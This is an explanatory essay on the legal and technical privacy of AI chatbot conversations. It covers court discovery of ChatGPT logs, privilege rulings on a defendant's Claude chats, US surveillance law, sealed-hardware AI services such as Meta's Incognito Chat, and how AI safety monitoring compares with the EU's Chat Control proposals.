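The chats in the copyright case are safer than AOL's searches in some ways. AOL put its data on the web, whereas the protective order limits disclosure outside the case, and OpenAI says its access controls stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. AOL also grouped each person's searches together, while the random sample of 20 million chats rarely includes many by the same person. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample contains at most about one in 500 of them.

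However, a single chat can reveal much more than a web search. In Waldvogel and De Vynck's Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, an expert points out that a log contains the whole exchange, including the background the user gave. A lawyer who knew a couple could recognise them in a chat about their divorce even without their names, and so could an acquaintance who obtained the files in a breach.

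The News Plaintiffs have asked the court to punish OpenAI for telling it that the company had no tool to search its logs for their articles. They allege that OpenAI had already run such searches. If they are right, users also have a grievance, because the court could have considered a targeted search before ordering OpenAI to hand over millions of their chats. No ruling on the request appears to be public. At the start of November, the News Plaintiffs were also still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

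### Heppner's conversations with Claude

In the other leading case, FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner in November 2025 and searched his home under a warrant. Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, pleaded not guilty. The agents seized about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with Claude. He had used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but he later gave them the results.

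The lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. He considered it enough that Claude is not a lawyer, but he also held that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train Claude on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.

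Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But he had acted on his own initiative, and Claude tells people that it cannot give formal legal advice. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might have counted as their agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that Heppner had also given up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude.

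Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and that these documents neither came from the lawyers nor reflected their strategy.

The argument about confidentiality is the weakest part of the ruling. Webmail providers can also read messages and must hand them over in response to a warrant, yet people email their lawyers every day without losing the privilege. Law professors Roth and Wexler argue in their 2026 essay *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that clients only have to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation confidential and don't have to study the fine print of an online service.

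### Rulings that treated the chatbot as a tool

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman who was suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the defendants wanted the material. The judge held that the work-product doctrine protected it. A person normally loses that protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and the judge regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons".

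In March a federal court in Colorado took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*. Roth and Wexler caution that the court's comments may not be binding, because the defendant had asked only which AI program the plaintiff used.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The federal rule for civil cases expressly protects material that a party prepares, and people without lawyers are parties. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, and agents seized his documents under a search warrant. The main disagreement is over whether a client's own preparation counts as work product. Roth and Wexler say it does, citing the civil and criminal rules. They have the better argument on the civil rule. The criminal rule limits what a defendant must give prosecutors before trial, and Rakoff fairly answered that agents had seized these documents under a valid warrant.

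Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, object that under Rakoff's reasoning a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege, even though courts have long allowed clients to bring a human interpreter to a meeting with their lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that a chatbot replies to its user. Roth and Wexler partly agree, because people use chatbots to learn things they didn't know, which they can't do with a word processor.

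In the United States, treating a chatbot as a tool helped the user in *Warner*, because typing something into a tool does not disclose it to anyone. In Europe, the same treatment can hurt users, because a one-to-one chatbot conversation has no second person and so probably falls outside the EU rule against intercepting communications.

### Which rule protects against whom

People often speak of chats as "protected" or "unprotected", but US law has several separate protections, and each works against different people.

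| Protection | Police demand the chat | An opponent in a lawsuit demands it | The company reads it | The company reports it to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Probably requires a warrant | No effect | No effect | Generally no effect if the company acts on its own |
| Stored Communications Act, if it applies | Requires legal process, usually a warrant | May stop the company from handing over the text | Almost no effect | Allows it only in certain situations, such as emergencies |
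| Evidentiary privilege | Does not stop a valid warrant, but limits what prosecutors can use | Lets the user withhold privileged chats | No effect | Does not stop the report, but may keep the chat out of a trial |

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. To get a warrant, police must show a judge good reason to expect evidence of a crime and specify what they want to search.

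The biggest threat to that protection is the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Stein's remark about voluntary disclosure resembles this doctrine, though he was deciding a dispute between private parties.

Later cases have narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant for the content of emails, even though the provider can open them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a phone's location. Chat logs can reveal at least as much. But unlike an email provider, an AI company is the recipient of the user's messages, and people have always risked that whoever they confide in will go to the police.

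The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain companies may disclose what their users write. No court appears to have settled whether it covers chatbots. The Act applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and also to "computer storage or processing services", which seems to describe chatbots. But it protects text held by a processing service only if the company may not use that text to provide other services. OpenAI has the right to improve its models with people's chats, so the Act might not protect those chats.

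The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If OpenAI is the recipient of what people type to ChatGPT, it could consent itself, and the Act would protect very little. If OpenAI is only a service provider, it would have had a strong reason to refuse the newspapers' demand, because the Act has no exception for private lawsuits.

OpenAI's policy follows the Act's procedure for preserving data. When US police make a valid request, OpenAI saves a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. During that time, OpenAI may keep a chat even if the user deletes it.

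Evidentiary privilege mainly determines what people can keep out of legal proceedings. Roth and Wexler note that courts have consistently refused to block warrants to online providers, even when the data might include privileged material. In June 2026 a judge in *United States v. Kim* likewise refused to block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations. After a seizure, a separate team or an independent lawyer can remove the privileged parts before prosecutors see the data.

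### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI for the content of chats rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 146 in the first half of 2026.

| Company and period | Requests for account data only | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
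| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 requests in late 2025. It disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic complied with both content requests it received, which concerned eight accounts. It had not published figures for 2026 when it last updated its transparency page in July.

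The table leaves out national security requests, which US companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for late 2025. The table also leaves out chats that police find on a suspect's own phone or computer, as they did in Heppner's case, and the private lawsuits that have exposed far more conversations than any government request is known to have exposed.

An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand chats from the user. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm he said their platforms had done to his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations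 in only 12 public court cases over two years, but much lawsuit evidence never becomes public.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a phrase

EFF, the US digital rights group, argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs, as it does for letters and emails. That is probably right, but the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the question, and the law is less settled than EFF suggests. OpenAI already asks US police for a warrant before it discloses the content of conversations. EFF thinks Anthropic should state the warrant requirement more precisely.

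EFF is more worried about orders that police use to find a suspect from a phrase. Police have asked search engines to identify everyone who typed certain words, and they could ask an AI company to do the same for prompts. An order covering the phrase "how to get abortion pills" would expose many people who had done nothing wrong. EFF argues that such orders often fail to meet the requirement to specify what police want to search.

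OpenAI's policy requires US police to identify the account they are asking about, which appears to rule out bulk requests. A court could still order one, and if the newspapers are right about OpenAI's search tools, the company could no longer object that complying was technically impossible. EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish regular counts of requests, including bulk orders. OpenAI and Anthropic already notify users in most cases and publish counts, but their reports have no separate category for bulk orders.

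Requiring the government to get a warrant would not have helped the users in the copyright case, where newspapers sought the logs, or Heppner, because the FBI had a warrant.

### Sam Altman's "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the court order to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested an "AI privilege" that would treat a conversation with an AI like one with a lawyer or a doctor. Roth and Wexler note that federal judges could create this privilege without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court recognized a similar privilege for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), because patients would not speak openly without it and the benefit outweighed the loss of evidence.

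Some of that reasoning fits chatbots. The teenager's lawyer said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend. But people also use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and writing invoices, and occasionally for help with crimes. A general AI privilege would therefore cover almost anything a person might type, while a therapist's privilege is limited to a recognisable kind of conversation. Roth and Wexler mention a suspect in recent Florida killings who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and they think such conversations should remain available as evidence.

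Rakoff objected that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", for example with a professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. An AI company owes its users no comparable duties. This is a strong objection to extending the lawyer's privilege unchanged to AI conversations, but a legislature could create the duties together with the privilege.

An AI privilege would also protect OpenAI. If each user held the privilege, the newspapers could hardly have obtained 20 million conversations, because removing names does not normally end a privilege and nobody could ask that many users to waive it. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, British Columbia wants the dead shooter's chats to show what OpenAI knew. Lawyer-client privilege survives the client's death, and an AI privilege modelled on it could keep those chats from the province unless lawmakers wrote an exception.

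### Roth and Wexler's narrower proposal

Roth and Wexler would apply existing law instead of creating a new privilege. Courts already protect some conversations between a client and an outsider that are needed for the lawyer's work. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which concerned an accountant, required the outsider's help to be "necessary, or at least highly useful". The client may choose the outsider, so it should not matter that Heppner's lawyers never told him to use Claude.

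Under this test, a defendant who used a chatbot to organize a confused account of events before meeting an overworked public defender would have a good claim, but someone who asked for a second opinion out of curiosity would not. The person claiming the privilege must prove need, not just convenience. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might still have lost.

Their proposal avoids protecting every conversation, but it makes the protection hard to predict. People have to decide what to type before a judge decides whether they needed to type it. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court warned that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". People without a lawyer could not use this test, because the privilege exists to help a lawyer advise a client. They would have to rely on the work-product doctrine, which courts apply to them inconsistently. That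 doctrine covers only preparation for a lawsuit or trial, so it would not have protected the teenager's question about his father.

### Whether a privilege would restrain the AI company

None of these privileges would stop an AI company from scanning conversations, letting contractors read them or closing an account. In the Florida case, Anthropic could still have reported the woman's messages to the police, and deputies could still have gone to her home. A privilege might have kept her words out of a trial, as happened with the postal worker who told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor.

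OpenAI's monitoring could weaken the privilege Altman wants. Rakoff found that Heppner's chats were not confidential, partly because of what Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to do with them. A court that followed his reasoning could reach the same conclusion about ChatGPT, since OpenAI lets contractors read chats to improve its replies. OpenAI might have to give up some of its own access to chats before it could get the privilege.

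Altman's comparison with doctors leaves out their duty of confidentiality, the rule that would limit OpenAI most. This duty is separate from any privilege in court. It restricts what doctors may do with a patient's information outside court, and patients can complain or sue if a doctor breaks it. A similar duty for AI companies would have to state which staff may open a conversation, for what purposes, and how serious a danger must be before the company may tell the police.

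## AI services built so that the provider cannot read the conversation

Most legal protections for AI chats limit what a company may do with text it can read. Some companies are instead building AI services whose conversations they can't read. In May 2026, Meta began rolling out one such service, Incognito Chat, in WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app. If it works as Meta describes, Meta has no chats to show a contractor or hand to a court, but it also can't notice that a user is planning an attack.

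### Why ordinary end-to-end encryption does not fit a chatbot

WhatsApp can deliver an encrypted message to the recipient's phone without being able to read it, but a chatbot needs the readable text to produce an answer. Companies have long encrypted data on the network and on disk. However, Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that a prompt sits in the computer's memory as plain text while the model processes it.

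The provider runs the model, so it is usually one end of the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that encrypting messages on their way to OpenAI would still leave the company with sensitive text that it could give to the police.

Cryptographic techniques can compute on data that stays scrambled, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls them expensive and esoteric. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) write that existing privacy techniques either worsen a model's answers or run several orders of magnitude slower. At a thousandth of the normal speed, a two-second reply would take more than half an hour.

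### Whom the user has to trust

The simplest solution is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The text never has to leave the device, so the user only has to trust the makers of the device and the app. The EFF article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) calls this "less concerning" than sending messages to a company's server. But a phone can run only fairly small models.

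A company can also run the model on its servers and encrypt only the saved history. Proton's *Lumo*, an AI assistant from the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, stores chats in a form that only the user's device can decrypt. This protects old chats if a thief copies the stored files or a court demands them. But the model still has to process each new message unencrypted, and users have to trust Proton not to copy it at that moment. Proton says that it keeps no logs and that Lumo's code is open source. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for hidden logging, but it doesn't prove that Proton's servers run the same code.

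A trusted execution environment is sealed hardware meant to prove that the provider cannot read the conversation. The model runs in a part of the server that the processor closes off from everyone else, including the company's own administrators. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the user's device checks that statement before sending anything. Users no longer have to rely on the company's promises about its staff, but they have to trust the chip maker, the software and the experts who inspect it.

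### How Meta's Private Processing handles a message

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how it works. Suppose the writer types "I could kill my brother for this" into an Incognito Chat:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
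2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway checks the credential and chooses a sealed machine without learning the address. Since Meta doesn't know who is asking, it can't steer one particular person to a machine it has tampered with.
3. The phone sends the machine a random number. The machine creates a new pair of keys, and its AMD processor signs a report that covers the random number, the public key and digital fingerprints of the software. The random number prevents Meta from reusing an old report, and the key ties the report to this connection.
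4. The phone checks the signature using an AMD key built into the app. It also looks for proof that the software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and that Meta has not withdrawn that version. If a check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone and the machine agree on a temporary key, which the phone uses to encrypt the remark. The machine decrypts it, passes it to the model over a connection with similar checks, and encrypts the reply.
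6. The machine discards the text when it has finished and writes nothing to storage. To continue the conversation, the phone has to send the earlier messages again each time.

For some features, the phone sends its messages directly to the machine after step 4. Meta may then see the phone's internet address, but not the text.

The log doesn't stop Meta from installing software that leaks chats, but Meta would have to record that software where outsiders could find it. Meta promises to release the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Researchers can therefore check where the text can go but can't fully examine how the models have learned to respond to it.

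The log may not have worked properly at first. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May and found 30 still at their first entry and ten not yet started. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could verify the system at launch, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.

### Known weaknesses

Before launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. Meta fixed all eight, according to Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) still warns that sealed hardware is no "silver bullet", because anything the system does not measure or check can give attackers a way in. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days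 reviewing an earlier WhatsApp feature that uses the same system. It noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together.

Researchers have also defeated the protections of such hardware in laboratories, sometimes with physical access to the machine. Others have inferred secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Meta acknowledges in its paper that AMD does not promise to prevent every attack that uses such side effects, and that some data moves unencrypted between graphics processors.

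These attacks are more relevant because Meta owns the machines. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of such systems "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The criticism is fair, since the design is meant to protect users from Meta itself. But secretly carrying out a physical attack on its own servers would be a much bigger step for Meta than opening a stored chat. The design also protects users from curious employees and demands for old logs, which are more common dangers.

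### What the main services offer

| Service | Where the model reads the text | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | On the device, on Apple's sealed servers, or on sealed servers at Google | Works only with Apple devices |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | On Meta's sealed servers | Text only, with no memory between sessions |
| Google's Private AI Compute | On Google's sealed servers | Introduced for certain phone features, not ordinary Gemini chats |
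| Confer | On sealed servers | Launched with openly available models, not those of the leading AI companies |
| Proton's Lumo | On Proton's servers | Users must trust Proton while the model works |

Apple introduced its sealed servers, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and announced in June 2026 that it would extend the system to Google's data centres. The new version of Siri handles a request on the device if it can, then tries Apple's servers, and uses Google's data centres only when necessary (9to5Mac, 2026). Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its devices will trust only software it has approved, even on Google's machines. For parts that could leak data, attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers, so one compromised supplier should not be enough to fake the attestation. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer, and in July InfoQ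 (2026) described the extension as a preview that runs alongside Apple's own servers.

In August, the launch page for Meta's Incognito Chat still said that the service would roll out "over the coming months". A session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* also announced Side Chat, which will answer questions about an existing WhatsApp conversation. If a user asked it what their sister meant by a reply, the sister's words would also go to Meta's sealed machine. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting is meant to let people keep their messages out of AI features.

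Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, initially for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings. Confer, from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses sealed hardware and encrypts saved chats so that only the user's devices can decrypt them.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer anything similar for personal accounts. Sam Altman was considering encryption for ChatGPT's temporary chats in August 2025, but encrypting all of ChatGPT would be harder because features such as long-term memory depend on OpenAI's access to the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published research on sealed hardware for AI models in 2025. But Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since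 announced a programme that will let companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

### What happens to safety monitoring

The review process that OpenAI and Anthropic use can't work in a service built this way, because nobody at the company can open a flagged chat, compare it with the user's earlier ones or report it to the police. A user can still choose to send a conversation to the company, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to.

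Some safeguards still work in these services. The model can refuse a request or direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. Christakis and Swire describe separate classifiers inside Meta's sealed system that can block an answer, and temporary blocks for users who keep trying to get around the safeguards. Meta does not learn the result. According to Meta's paper, the system also hides how much data goes to the classifiers, because the amount could reveal what they decided.

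These safeguards are weakest against danger that builds up over time. The machine keeps no data between sessions, so the classifiers can check only what the phone sends during the current one. Such a system could not have detected the rise in flagged messages that Adam Raine's parents allege. The phone could store a history and send it to the sealed machine, but the user could delete that history.

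Sealing also affects who is liable. Many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the company knew, so a company that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. Christakis and Swire point out that a company avoids this problem if it can't read chats, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous. They suggest holding companies responsible for how they design the model and its classifiers. That makes sense, but a victim's family would struggle to prove that a chatbot had encouraged the killer if neither the company nor the phone had stored the conversation.

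Police will probably object that they are losing evidence, as they have with encrypted messengers. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators now have many other sources, including location records, data about devices and cloud backups. This is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but it is less convincing when a report from the AI company would have been police's first sign of danger.

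Supporters of sealed chats argue that monitoring has drawbacks too. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* gives the example of a person who has a worrying symptom but doesn't feel safe asking an AI about it, and so never asks. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, or how many attacks a sealed chatbot would prevent companies from reporting.

### Whether a sealed check is client-side scanning

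Like client-side scanning, a classifier in a sealed machine checks a message at one end of an encrypted conversation, where the text is readable. Christakis and Swire describe Meta's design as moving the endpoint of the encryption from the recipient's device to sealed hardware in Meta's data centre. Critics could therefore call the classifier an endpoint scanner, even though it does not run on the user's phone. They could add that the company decides what the classifier looks for and might later make it look for more, perhaps because a government told it to.

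Defenders have a good reply as long as the classifier can only block an answer. The model has to read the message anyway, so the check doesn't expose the message to anyone else. If the writer's remark about the brother triggered a refusal, only the writer would know. The check also covers only what the user sends to the chatbot, not photos or messages to other people.

Their position is weaker if the check reports its results. OpenAI is developing such a system for businesses that use its models in their own software. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across many requests. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff can't read the text. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for people to review.

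This could work for a company that has its own records and can investigate an alert or appeal a decision. Using the same method to report individual ChatGPT users to the police would be much riskier. Planned attacks are so rare that almost every alert would be wrong, and reviewers could not read the conversations to find the mistakes.

In November 2025, OpenAI said its long-term plans for ChatGPT included encryption that would make chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Software would look for dangers, and a small team might review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. Reviewers could read a chat only if the system could release it to them, so OpenAI could still get access to some chats.

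A system with this exception might have caught the Tumbler Ridge shooter while keeping most people's chats private. But everyone's privacy would depend on how readily the software released a conversation, and OpenAI could change that setting. Attestation could make such changes harder to hide. Meta already lists the thresholds for its "integrity checks" among the items it records in its public log, so outsiders should be able to see when they change, even if they can't see why.

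## Which objections to message scanning also apply to AI conversations

The table compares the EU's rules and proposals for private messages with what OpenAI and Anthropic do with ordinary one-to-one chats.

| | Interim regulation | Parliament's permanent law | Council's permanent law | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to search | The company | A court | The company | The company |
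| Whose text the company searches | Potentially all users of an unencrypted service | Users or groups with a suspected link to abuse material | Potentially all users of a service that scans | Potentially all users |
| What it looks for | Known and new abuse images, grooming | Abuse images; Parliament's negotiators now want known ones only | Known and new abuse images, grooming | Anything its usage policy forbids, including threats and fraud |
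| Who reviews the results | Company staff, except for matches with known images | The EU Centre | Company staff, then the EU Centre | Staff or contractors, once software has flagged a chat |
| Who receives reports | Police, or a body such as NCMEC | Police, through the EU Centre | Police, through the EU Centre | Police for threats, NCMEC for child abuse |
| What a wrongly flagged user can do | Complain to the company or a data protection authority, or go to court | Challenge the order in court | Complain or go to court, as under the interim regulation | Appeal to the company against a ban; in the EU, also use GDPR rights |
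| What the law requires someone to publish | Yearly company reports with error rates, and national figures | Yearly reports by companies and authorities | Yearly reports by companies and authorities | No error rates or referral totals; companies choose what to release |

In the first two rows, AI monitoring resembles the Council's model, because a company decides and can search everyone's text. In most of the other rows, AI companies have more freedom than any of the EU texts would give a messaging company.

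### Searching people nobody suspects

Stefan von Raumer, president of the Deutscher Anwaltverein, says that mass surveillance without suspicion remains incompatible with the rule of law even when companies do it voluntarily. According to Reuter, he wants every search of private communications to require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and a named suspect. He also wants lawyers' messages to stay confidential.

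His description fits ChatGPT, whose software screens conversations whether or not anyone suspects the user. But a chatbot has to process the text to answer it, so a classifier that only decides whether the chatbot should refuse adds little intrusion. The intrusion is much greater when a reviewer opens the chat, the company keeps it for two years, or the police receive it. Von Raumer's objection applies almost in full to those steps.

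His remedy is harder to apply to AI conversations, because Parliament's model depends partly on other people to raise suspicion. If someone tells their sister that they plan to kill their brother, she can call the police. Nobody else sees the conversation if the same person tells a chatbot, so a company that had to wait for suspicion would rarely have a reason to look. This is a good argument for some screening of AI conversations. It also applies to certain private messages, since two abusers who exchange pictures won't report each other.

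In a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2026), 47 per cent of Europeans were concerned about businesses accessing their private online communication without permission. Between 37 and 42 per cent had the same concern about the police, their own government or its intelligence services. The survey covered messaging apps, and there appears to be no comparable EU-wide poll about chatbots.

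### What people stop saying

Surveillance can also silence people who have nothing to hide from the police. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), who surveyed 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, describe how people notice that companies or governments collect their data, expect something bad to come of it, and hold back online. EFF expects the same to happen with chatbots that lack privacy protections, including among people who seek help from them.

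Much of the evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. The Intercept (2016) describes a study of Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations. The study found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The Intercept also cites a PEN America survey in which one in six writers said they had curbed what they wrote. The search data are better evidence because they record what people did, although other events that year may also have affected searches.

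In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked people how they would react to four hypothetical situations, including government and corporate surveillance. Government surveillance and legal threats sent to them personally deterred them most. The survey covered more than 1,200 US adults, and women and young people may be more affected, according to Penney's 2017 Slate article *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* His ranking suggests that people would fear a company's software alone less than the prospect of the police, so AI companies may cause more self-censorship by reporting users than by screening them.

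People may overestimate how much monitoring would change their behavior. In a November 2023 experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, researchers reminded a randomly chosen group about government surveillance. That group answered sensitive questions about three percentage points less often. Assuring another group of privacy made no difference, so a company's promise of privacy may not restore trust either.

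A Swedish poll got much larger numbers by asking people what they would do. Public First surveyed 1,044 adults in April 2026 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Alexandersson reports that 30 per cent said they would probably censor themselves or avoid criticising public institutions, and 27 per cent said they would be unlikely to discuss politics online. The poll asked about police access to encrypted messages. Alexandersson treats the results as a judgment on Chat Control, but the interim regulation excludes encrypted messages.

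There is less evidence about AI users. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examines how women use chatbots to ask about sexual and reproductive health. Some participants feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot could flag them. They tended to dismiss vaguer dangers, such as the sale of anonymised data. Participants often considered chatbots riskier than search engines, but the chatbots' follow-up questions encouraged them to reveal more.

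Other surveys find that people worry but keep talking to chatbots. Tran and colleagues found a "stark disconnect" between ChatGPT users' concerns and their behaviour. Spread Privacy's *Survey*, published by the search company DuckDuckGo, found that 32 per cent of AI users have confided something to a chatbot that they had kept from someone such as a parent, a friend or their doctor. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

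These surveys don't show that monitoring is harmless. Many users may not know that a person can read their chats, and people who have stopped asking about an illness leave no record of the question. AI companies could look for such changes in behavior without opening individual chats. Anthropic, for instance, could use Clio to see whether the share of conversations about suicide or violence fell after the Florida arrest became news, though a change in Claude's users or replies could also cause a fall.

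The objection therefore applies to AI conversations too, though nobody has measured how large the effect is. It may matter more for chatbots, because people turn to them for help with things they can't tell anyone else. Reformers also face a difficulty, because clearer warnings about monitoring would give users a fairer choice but would probably make more of them hold back.

### Mistaken reports

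The researchers who signed the latest open letter on Chat Control warn that tools for detecting abuse images and grooming cannot be relied on. False positives could expose innocent people's private information, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

The problem of rare events is even worse for planned attacks than for abuse images. But OpenAI refers about 200 users a quarter to police worldwide, while German police alone receive about 200,000 NCMEC reports a year. Even if most of OpenAI's referrals were wrong, they would affect far fewer people.

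But for each of those people, the mistake may be harder to correct. An officer can see that a wrongly flagged beach photo is harmless, but one who reads "I could kill my brother for this" has to work out what the writer meant, and the writer cannot prove it was a joke. A police visit can itself be dangerous. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as an example of what is at stake when companies refer users to the police.

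AI companies can reduce mistakes by reading the whole conversation. The interim regulation doesn't allow text-scanning software to do this with private messages. Critics of both errors and intrusion have to accept that limiting one may increase the other. The best compromise is probably to let reviewers read more context in the few cases they might refer to the police, and much less in the rest.

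### From one offence to many

Alexandersson (2026), in *Borde inte Chat Control vara en röd linje?*, argues that once the EU allows scanning without suspicion, it can easily extend both the purpose and the method. For private messages, this is a prediction, because the interim regulation covers only child sexual abuse. Lawmakers would have to change it before a company could rely on it to scan for terrorism or drug dealing.

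The objection that message scanning could expand over time also applies to AI conversations, where companies already expand their monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic can look for any conduct their policies forbid, and can add to the list without a parliament's approval. They can also change how they monitor, as OpenAI did when it introduced safety summaries.

A wider list isn't always worse. A company that looked only for child abuse would have to ignore a detailed plan to attack a school, and few people would want that. The main weakness is that the company alone decides which additions are justified. It also has to decide whose law counts, since a conversation about getting an abortion may be ordinary medical care in one place and evidence of a crime in another. A policy against "illegal activity" would leave reviewers to decide which law applies, while one that names specific serious harms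 would leave them less to decide.

### Offenders who go elsewhere

Security researchers and privacy campaigners argue that message scanning mainly catches careless offenders, because careful ones can encrypt files themselves or use another service. Avoiding monitoring is even easier with AI, because a chatbot user can switch alone, while someone who leaves a messenger has to persuade their contacts to move too. The chatbot user can choose a service with sealed hardware, or download a model and run it at home.

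That weakens the case for monitoring as a defence against careful planners. It applies less to people in a crisis, or people who type without thinking about who might read it. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, the shooter opened another ChatGPT account instead of moving to a more private service. Companies also still find abuse images in unencrypted messages, although encrypted messengers have been free for years. Some dangerous people evidently don't switch to more private services, but nobody knows how many do.

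Ordinary users may leave as well. If enough of them move to services that nobody can monitor, the companies will no longer see the conversations of some of the people they hoped to help.

### "Voluntary" monitoring under pressure

Critics of the Council's mandate say that the scanning it calls voluntary would not be voluntary. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the argument that the text rewards or penalises services depending on whether they scan. Lawmakers have tried to address this objection. According to Patrick Breyer, a sentence added to the Council's draft in November 2025 states that nothing in the draft should "be understood as imposing any detection obligations on providers". Alexandersson reports that after the September 2026 trilogue, Parliament's negotiators also secured a clarification that authorities may not use the risk-reduction rules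 to push companies into mass scanning.

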